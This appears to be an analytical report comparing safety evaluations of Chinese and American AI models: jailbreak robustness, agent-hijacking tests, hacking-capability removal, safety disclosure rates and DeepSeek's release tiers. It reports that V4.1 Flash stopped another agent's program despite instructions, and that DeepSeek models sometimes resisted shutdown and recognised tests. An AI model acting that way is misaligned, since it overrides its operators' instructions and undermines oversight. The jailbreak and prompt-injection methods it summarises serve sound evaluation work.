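Jailbreaks remained the model's main weakness. Concordia AI tested it with adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts according to the model's responses. These attacks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. If the losses were measured without guardrails, then even with them, the score in the subject where they helped least was still at least 20 points lower than before the attacks.

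This could still be an improvement on the May result. A model that starts near 100 and loses 65 points keeps about a third of its safety score, whereas FAR.AI's simpler attacks left the April version with almost nothing. But the two groups scored answers differently, and nobody has published results from running FAR.AI's three attacks on the August version.

Concordia AI also measured how much harm V4-Pro could do if it complied, and judged its dangerous abilities to be below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It was less willing than the April version to argue for harmful positions, but still more willing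 than the other models.

DeepSeek commissioned the work, which is a reason for caution. Concordia AI says that the two agreed on the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. The criticism in the results makes that believable.

DeepSeek's next release, V4.1 Flash, came out on 17 October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek. It found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones that gave the model access to potentially dangerous tools. But in one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory despite being told not to interfere with it.

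Fangcun and Concordia AI both found that DeepSeek's models sometimes resisted being shut down, and both warned that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Fangcun tested whether V4.1 Flash exceeds its instructions or evades oversight, so its results are little help in judging whether the model is any harder to jailbreak than V4-Pro. That matters because V4.1 Flash spread quickly and, according to Fangcun, was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release.

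### GLM-5.2 and the importance of framing

The best results for a Chinese open-weight model come from CAISI, a US government center that tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a few weeks after the model's release. CAISI ran the downloaded weights without a filter.

For the cyber test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with tasks such as sabotage and evading security software. Much hacking knowledge has legitimate uses, so each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. CAISI also counted the relevant details in each answer, and the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers.

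That is a big change from R1-0528, against which a single common jailbreak had worked almost every time. CAISI used new requests in 2026, and only 30 of them, so each one moves the score by more than three percentage points. But the choice of requests is unlikely to explain a difference this large, especially since CAISI gave the attacker more jailbreaks to choose from this time.

GLM-5.2 also resisted all of CAISI's agent hijacking attacks. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents in a simulated workplace like AgentDojo's. For each of the twelve combinations of four attacker goals and three hiding places, CAISI used practice scenarios to pick the best of 31 public attacks, then measured how well that attack worked on new scenarios.

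Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 against public attacks, so CAISI also used software that generates new attacks for each model and keeps improving them. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one attacker goal and one hiding place, with five runs, so it gives a rough ordering of the models at best.

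GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test in which an agent receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and has to build a working attack on it. The tasks state no criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 could take up to 300 turns on each and never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, and zero refusals in ten is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as

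$$1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 31\%$$

Even at the top of that range, GLM-5.2 would help with most such tasks. An attacker can therefore get help without a jailbreak by leaving out the reason for wanting the exploit.

It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. Security professionals build exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, and Hugging Face's staff had turned to GLM-5.2 because commercial models blocked their investigation of a real attack. If a model refuses all exploit work, criminals can do less harm with it, but it is also less useful to the victims of attacks.

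GLM-5.2's limited skill reduces the risk somewhat. The model reached 21.4% of the possible milestones across all 41 ExploitBench tasks, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. CAISI turned off the American models' filters for this comparison to measure their full ability.

Biology was the other weakness. With or without jailbreaks, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and its answers contained more of the relevant detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

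The American models, Opus and GPT-5.5, were tested with their public filters on, so part of the gap in biology may come from those filters and not from better-trained refusals. A fairer test of Z.ai's training would compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model. CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 tests.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

Outside testers have studied the capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi models more than their refusals. NIST's December 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability and censorship but not jailbreaks. The model was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and much less so in English, where it agreed with about 7% of the official talking points. CAISI later tested Kimi K2.6 alongside GLM-5.2, which appeared more robust than the other Chinese models against both jailbreaks and hijacking.

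The British and American government institutes tested the next model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. K3 was better at both than GLM-5.2. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

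The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. But two successive Chinese models readily did offensive security work when nobody mentioned a criminal purpose, and the second was noticeably better at it.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) provides some evidence about K3's ordinary refusals. Agarwal ran the published weights on another company's servers, without a filter and with the chain of thought turned off. K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous. Through Moonshot's own service, it refused 98% of the unsafe requests but also 70% of the harmless ones, often by returning an empty response. Agarwal attributes this to Moonshot's filter. DeepSeek's filter had achieved good safety scores for R1 in much the same way, by greatly increasing refusals.

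Agarwal also reports that K3 did well on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, scoring 0.048, where 0 is safest. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 0.032. Agarwal treats this as a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, but the audit used 313 prompts, the number of plain requests in the set, so it probably tested direct requests. V4-Pro's good score would then agree with FAR.AI's finding that V4-Pro reliably refuses those. The numbers are only a rough guide because one person did the audit, and its appendix and main text give different refusal figures.

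### Taking the hacking material out

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, less capable of hacking before publishing its weights, rather than only teaching it to refuse. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

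Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a version trained without them. In the test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model gets the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing, with the program's usual protections switched on.

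| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek's model, also from Moonshot's test, appear in Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only a small part of the improvement since K3:

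$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} \approx 17\%$$

K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than its predecessor despite the cuts. Maier explains that hacking skill had risen steadily as Moonshot trained the model more. Much of that skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues had far more success removing knowledge of biological weapons, which is easier to separate from everything else a model needs to know.

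K3.1 Pro scored lower than V4.1 Flash, an open model that DeepSeek had released six days earlier, but it would have scored higher without the cuts. By Moonshot's own measure, the release therefore gave attackers little that they couldn't already get from DeepSeek. OpenAI had made the same marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, and it has the same weakness here.

Someone with enough hacking data might be able to train the lost skill back in, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how hard that would be.

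### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models have some of the highest scores for resisting jailbreaks of any developer's models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 models and left any filters on, since that is what users encounter. Qwen3.5 scored between 98 and 99 out of 100, above Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, while R1 scored 51.8.

Qwen3.5 achieved this partly by refusing a large number of harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues found that stronger safety training generally led to more wrongful refusals across the models they tested. Their three jailbreak tests use methods published in 2023, so Alibaba had plenty of time to prepare for them. A high score on these tests suggests that Alibaba had dealt with well-known attacks, which DeepSeek had failed to do with V4-Pro, but it doesn't show that Qwen3.5 would withstand a new one.

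### The leading American models

American models have improved too, but unevenly. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four American companies through the companies' own services, with their filters running (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject. The subjects were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests for each.

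The attacks combined 67 known techniques in different ways. Software put together 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. To save money, each combination was first tried on a few requests, and only combinations that looked promising were run on the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
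|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's previous models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, either. This is far better than anything FAR.AI found for V4-Pro, but it doesn't show that the models are secure. With zero successes in 1,000 random combinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.37%, which would mean several hundred thousand working jailbreaks among the more than 100 million possible combinations. The tests also left out adaptive attacks, which take more resources but tend to work better against well-defended models.

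FAR.AI did not include Chinese models on the leaderboard. But all three of its attacks on V4-Pro succeeded on at least 98% of requests in every subject, so each would easily have met the 75% threshold. The leaderboard used different requests, but on this evidence V4-Pro belonged with Grok and Gemini rather than Claude and GPT. Timm and colleagues trusted the jailbroken V4-Pro enough to have it draft many of the leaderboard's harmful requests and the sample answers used to build the marking scheme.

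By mid-2026, a model's country of origin was a poor guide to how well it resisted jailbreaks. Google's and xAI's flagship models had serious weaknesses, while GLM-5.2 withstood most of the public attacks that CAISI tried with malicious cyber requests. The two most robust models in these tests were still American, and both were closed. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers of defence, including separate checks on the user's prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer. Chinese developers can add such layers to their own services, and Concordia AI's results suggest that DeepSeek's guardrails help considerably. But developers can't make people who download the weights use these guardrails, which is presumably why DeepSeek's December policy, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), requires tests without guardrails before an open release.

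## Do fast followers publish less safety work than the leaders?

Fast followers, whether American, European or Chinese, generally publish less about safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, though the leaders have also skipped or delayed reports. R1 had no model card with safety results. In its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek promises one for every general-purpose release.

### Nine releases out of 857

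In October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported how often Chinese AI developers publish safety results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found published safety results for 31 of the models (3.6%). Only nine models (1.1%) had results published by launch.

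SemiAnalysis counted results only if it could match them to a specific model. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, lists harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities as the subjects that qualified. Results for sixteen models came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Six of the 31 models remain unaccounted for. R1's results came 240 days after its release, nearly six times the median.

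Even the nine reports published on time contained little about safety. Four covered the model's behaviour, and three covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 report included the closest thing to a proper test of those abilities.

The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese developers look somewhat worse than they are. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so the count must include many minor models. If SemiAnalysis counted R1's six distilled versions separately, that one launch added seven releases. Few developers would write a separate safety report for each. The count also starts in 2021, before system cards were customary.

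Age can't be the main explanation, though. Reasoning models are all fairly recent, and Antipov reports that 93% of them had no published results.

A company may also test a model without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did with its internal evaluation of "frontier" risks. But the main limitation in comparing followers with leaders is that SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies. A similar count of every small model from Google or Meta might also produce a low percentage.

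### The same grades for everyone

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese and Western companies by the same criteria. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in these areas, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

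| Company | Country | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D |
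| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The gap between the top three and everyone else is much wider than any gap between countries. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 points, and the three Western followers (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77.

Earlier editions had a similar split. In the July 2025 edition, only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber terrorism. The December 2025 edition put xAI and Meta in the same lower tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found major gaps in what all five disclosed about risk assessment.

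### Does the index reward paperwork?

A company can raise its grade in this index by publishing more, without making its models any safer, while a company that tests thoroughly in private would get little credit for it. Under information sharing, for example, two indicators are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey.

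The Future of Life Institute found that what leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said publicly diverged from what their companies did, which made their stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

The grades for current harms depend less on what companies publish, because they draw on outside benchmarks of model behavior, along with privacy, safety incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C−, better than Meta, xAI and Mistral, which fits how well GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 did in the jailbreak tests. In risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside review, both companies failed, while Meta got a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai and Alibaba therefore seem to disclose less than some Western followers but have models that behave better.

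The overall grade's bias towards paperwork is a good reason not to use it to measure how safe a model is, but the bias matters much less when comparing who publishes more safety work.

### Late and missing reports in the West

The leaders' own safety reporting has gaps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. By SemiAnalysis's standard, Gemini would count as late, and GPT-4.1 might count as having no safety results.

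A report published on time can still be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not for chemical ones. Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment at the time also had no human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

Among the Western followers, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the next month. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI had a safety framework with risk thresholds, but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Mistral had not published a full framework, and its leaders tended to play down the most serious risks.

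Meta's record is better. It had published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, and it pays outsiders who find flaws that could lead to a catastrophe. Its written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the institute says Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Chinese, open or behind?

Nationality by itself explains little of the difference in scores. xAI and Mistral scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the averages for Chinese and Western followers are almost the same. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, but so did Mistral.

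Whether a developer publishes its weights doesn't explain the difference either. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a model card and reported its attempts to make the model dangerous through fine-tuning. xAI sells access to its flagship models through its own service and still got an F. A developer of open weights arguably has more reason to publish results before launch, because it can't recall the model if the results are bad.

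Being behind fits the grades best, since all six followers scored below all three leaders. If the ranking of the nine companies were random, the chance of the three leaders taking the top three places would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{9}{3}} = \frac{1}{84} \approx 1.2\%$$

But the leaders also have larger safety teams and have been writing these reports for longer, which could matter just as much. A company can also start as a follower and still publish safety work. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, released its chatbot Claude several months after ChatGPT and now has the highest grade in the index.

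A company's grade can also change quickly while its country and competitive position stay the same. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. This suggests that grades depend a good deal on what each company's managers decide.

### Rules and promises in China

Legal requirements may explain some of the difference in risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Mistral still came last, although it is based in the EU. Chinese rules mostly cover applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents. According to Antipov, they don't require developers of the most advanced models to test for dangerous capabilities.

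Chinese officials are aware of such risks. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from an isolated test environment, but sets no binding thresholds. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities had also begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models, covering concerns including data leaks and hallucinations.

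The other safety measures are voluntary. DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed a set of industry safety commitments in December 2024, a month before it released R1 without any safety results. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have since published version 2.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which companies can use to set their own limits. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. Moonshot had already tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

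### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy. Guancha noticed the next day that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, and described its contents from copies that social media users had saved. As of 5 December, DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal or reposted the document. It may be revising the text, or someone may have published it too early. It's unclear whether the policy is in force.

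The summary covers four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks, mainly a model's ability to carry out large-scale attacks.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning that a model makes it easier to design, obtain, spread or use such weapons.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model persuades or deceives large numbers of people, or influences people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The Beijing News lists self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals among the behaviours that this covers.

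For each area, DeepSeek says it will ask what a model can do, whether the model is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and developer interface. It tests every model it plans to publish with the service-level filter off, as downloaders would run it.

According to Yicai's Chinese edition, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. Asking about inclination is less useful when the weights are open, because someone who has them can train the inclination in, much as they can train refusals out. A downloadable model's abilities therefore matter more than its inclinations. DeepSeek seems to recognise part of this problem, since for more capable models it prefers safeguards that still work after release.

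DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine its tier, so the same model could be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for hacking.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
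|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight models, but below the best closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

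A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek bases its red lines on the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has five kinds. Each depends on where people use the model, who the attacker is, and what the model enables the attacker to do. DeepSeek says it won't go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Phoenix Tech lists the alternatives as pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous ability.

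DeepSeek's new ethics committee has at least seven members, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global reports that it invites outside experts only "when necessary". The people who build and sell the models therefore help decide whether to publish them, and the committee doesn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

The promised model cards would be a big improvement on what DeepSeek published with R1. According to the Chinese technology site Zhidx, DeepSeek must confirm in each release's documents that it evaluated the model under the policy, and name the risk areas it covered. It must also summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and explain why it decided to release the model. But DeepSeek only has to record the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders may be unable to check its safety claims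 about the most dangerous releases.

### Tiers that depend on rivals

DeepSeek's tiers compare a model with what other companies have released, not with a fixed level of danger. Let *c* be the model's ability in one risk area, *o* the ability of the best open-weight model and *f* that of the best closed model. If *o* is below *f*, the tier is

$$\text{tier} = \begin{cases} \text{L1} & \text{if } c < o \\ \text{L2} & \text{if } o \le c < f \\ \text{L3} & \text{if } c \ge f \end{cases}$$

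When rivals release stronger models, *o* and *f* rise. A model that would have been L3 can then become L2 and later L1, even though it is no less dangerous.

Moonshot's hacking test gives an idea of how fast this could happen. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026, solved 85.7%. Suppose those were the best open models before and after that release, and that DeepSeek used this test to set its tiers. A new model that solved 80% would have been at least L2 in September and needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but in November it would have been L1 and needed neither. Unless DeepSeek leaves its own models out of the comparison, each release can loosen the conditions for its next one.

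The strictest tier also rarely applies to a follower. Concordia AI judged the dangerous abilities of DeepSeek's August version of V4-Pro to be below those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek agreed, that version would be L1 in all of them, even though jailbreaks sharply lowered its safety scores. A model's tier depends on its abilities, so weak refusals don't raise it. DeepSeek would reach L3 only in areas where it had caught up with the leaders.

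One reasonable argument for relative tiers is the marginal-risk argument OpenAI made for gpt-oss. Another is that comparisons are easier to make than estimates of absolute danger. The Future of Life Institute complains that even the leaders' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

DeepSeek doesn't rely on comparison alone, either. L1 models must still pass a safety assessment, and Zhidx reports that the company's risk estimates must cover a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, much as Wallace and colleagues had recommended at OpenAI. But DeepSeek doesn't run its red-line analysis, which compares a model with a fixed limit, on L1 models. This is a weakness because, if the best open model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker one may have too. DeepSeek could fix this by running the analysis on every model it plans to publish.

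Some of the leaders' promises now also depend on what rivals do. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, and that some of them cited what competitors might do.

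## Does fast catch-up systematically outpace safety work?

Leading companies have cited competitors when weakening their promises to pause, so it matters how far behind those competitors are, and whether they are further behind on safety than on capability. Judging by R1, followers catch up on capability first and on safety much later. But one model isn't enough to establish a pattern, and researchers have measured the capability lag far better than the safety lag.

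### A version of the claim that could be false

Suppose a follower releases a model at time *t*. Let *T*<sub>c</sub> be the date when a leading developer first released a model that was equally capable, and *T*<sub>s</sub> the date when it first released one with equally good safeguards. The claim is that for most such releases

$$t - T_s > t - T_c$$

The left side is the safety lag and the right side is the capability lag. The release date *t* cancels out, which leaves *T*<sub>s</sub> < *T*<sub>c</sub>. A follower's model should therefore be compared with the leader's equally capable model, which is usually older, rather than with the leader's newest. The follower is further behind on safety than on capability if that older model already had better safeguards, but the claim is false if followers usually match those safeguards.

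R1 fits the claim that fast catch-up outpaces safety work, at least with OpenAI as the leader. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI announced o1, but it did worse under jailbreaks than GPT-4o in both Cisco's test and DeepSeek's own. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, eight months before R1, which would make the safety lag at least twice the capability lag. This figure is rough because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times and may have run filters in front of it.

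### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of the capability lag of DeepSeek's V4-Pro differ by a factor of four. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick them afterward to make V4-Pro look bad. Two of the tests used non-public tasks: a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. The table gives some of the scores.

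| Test | Subject | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software, public tasks | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software, private tasks | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| CAISI's overall score | All subjects | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

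V4-Pro matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, so it would appear two months behind on those subjects alone. It was well behind on the last three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek may have trained V4-Pro to do well on familiar kinds of questions, or the model may be better at exams than at long practical tasks.

### From test scores to months

CAISI's overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. If model *i* has ability *θ*<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has difficulty *δ*<sub>j</sub>, the chance that the model solves the task is

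$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

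Take a task that V4-Pro, with 800 points, solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher, and its odds are

$$10^{199/400} \approx 3.1$$

which is a 76% chance of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher. Its odds are about 14 to 1, or 93%.

CAISI works out a model's lag in months by comparing its score with those of earlier American models. V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, most closely matched GPT-5, from August 2025.

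The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject, and V4-Pro's results don't fit that assumption very well. Its 97% on OTIS-AIME implies almost three times Opus 4.6's odds of answering a question correctly, while the overall scores predict a third of Opus's odds. The two models' results differ by only one or two questions on a 30-question test, but V4-Pro also slightly beat Opus on the other two mathematics tests. The "eight months behind" figure averages subjects where V4-Pro was further behind with subjects where it was hardly behind.

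The average also depends on the weights. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it listed, so this one set of puzzles made up a fifth of the average unless CAISI also included older tests of the same skill. V4-Pro's hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, a problem Eric Hartford had already raised about CAISI's 2025 evaluation. His complaint is fair, but private tests are also the best protection against inflated scores, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. CAISI did check its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA result.

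In July, CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag may not have shrunk by two months, because the tests listed for GLM-5.2 no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4-Pro had done badly. Like DeepSeek, Z.ai rated its own model more favorably than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

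### The British estimate for hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. In internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

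AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including the 32-step attack it later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the "four to seven months" figure fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

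| Follower's model | Measured by | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | About 2 |
| V4-Pro | CAISI | Overall | About 8 |
| V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| V4-Pro | AISI | Simulated networks | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |

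AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months across all abilities. These estimates agree fairly well despite the testers' different methods, except for DeepSeek's own figure, which is well below the rest.

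All of them measure the lag from public releases. Leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind those models is longer.

### Why nobody has a comparable figure for safety

A jailbreak gets weaker once developers know about it and train against it, whereas a mathematics problem stays about as hard unless the answer leaks. Qwen3.5's excellent scores against attacks published in 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how it compares with a leading developer's model from 2023, which was exposed to those attacks when they were new.

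Testers also keep changing their methods. CAISI's 2025 and 2026 jailbreak tests, for example, used different attacks and requests. CAISI changes its capability tests too, but it runs enough models on overlapping sets of tasks to put all the models on one scale. Nobody has published a scale like that for resistance to jailbreaks.

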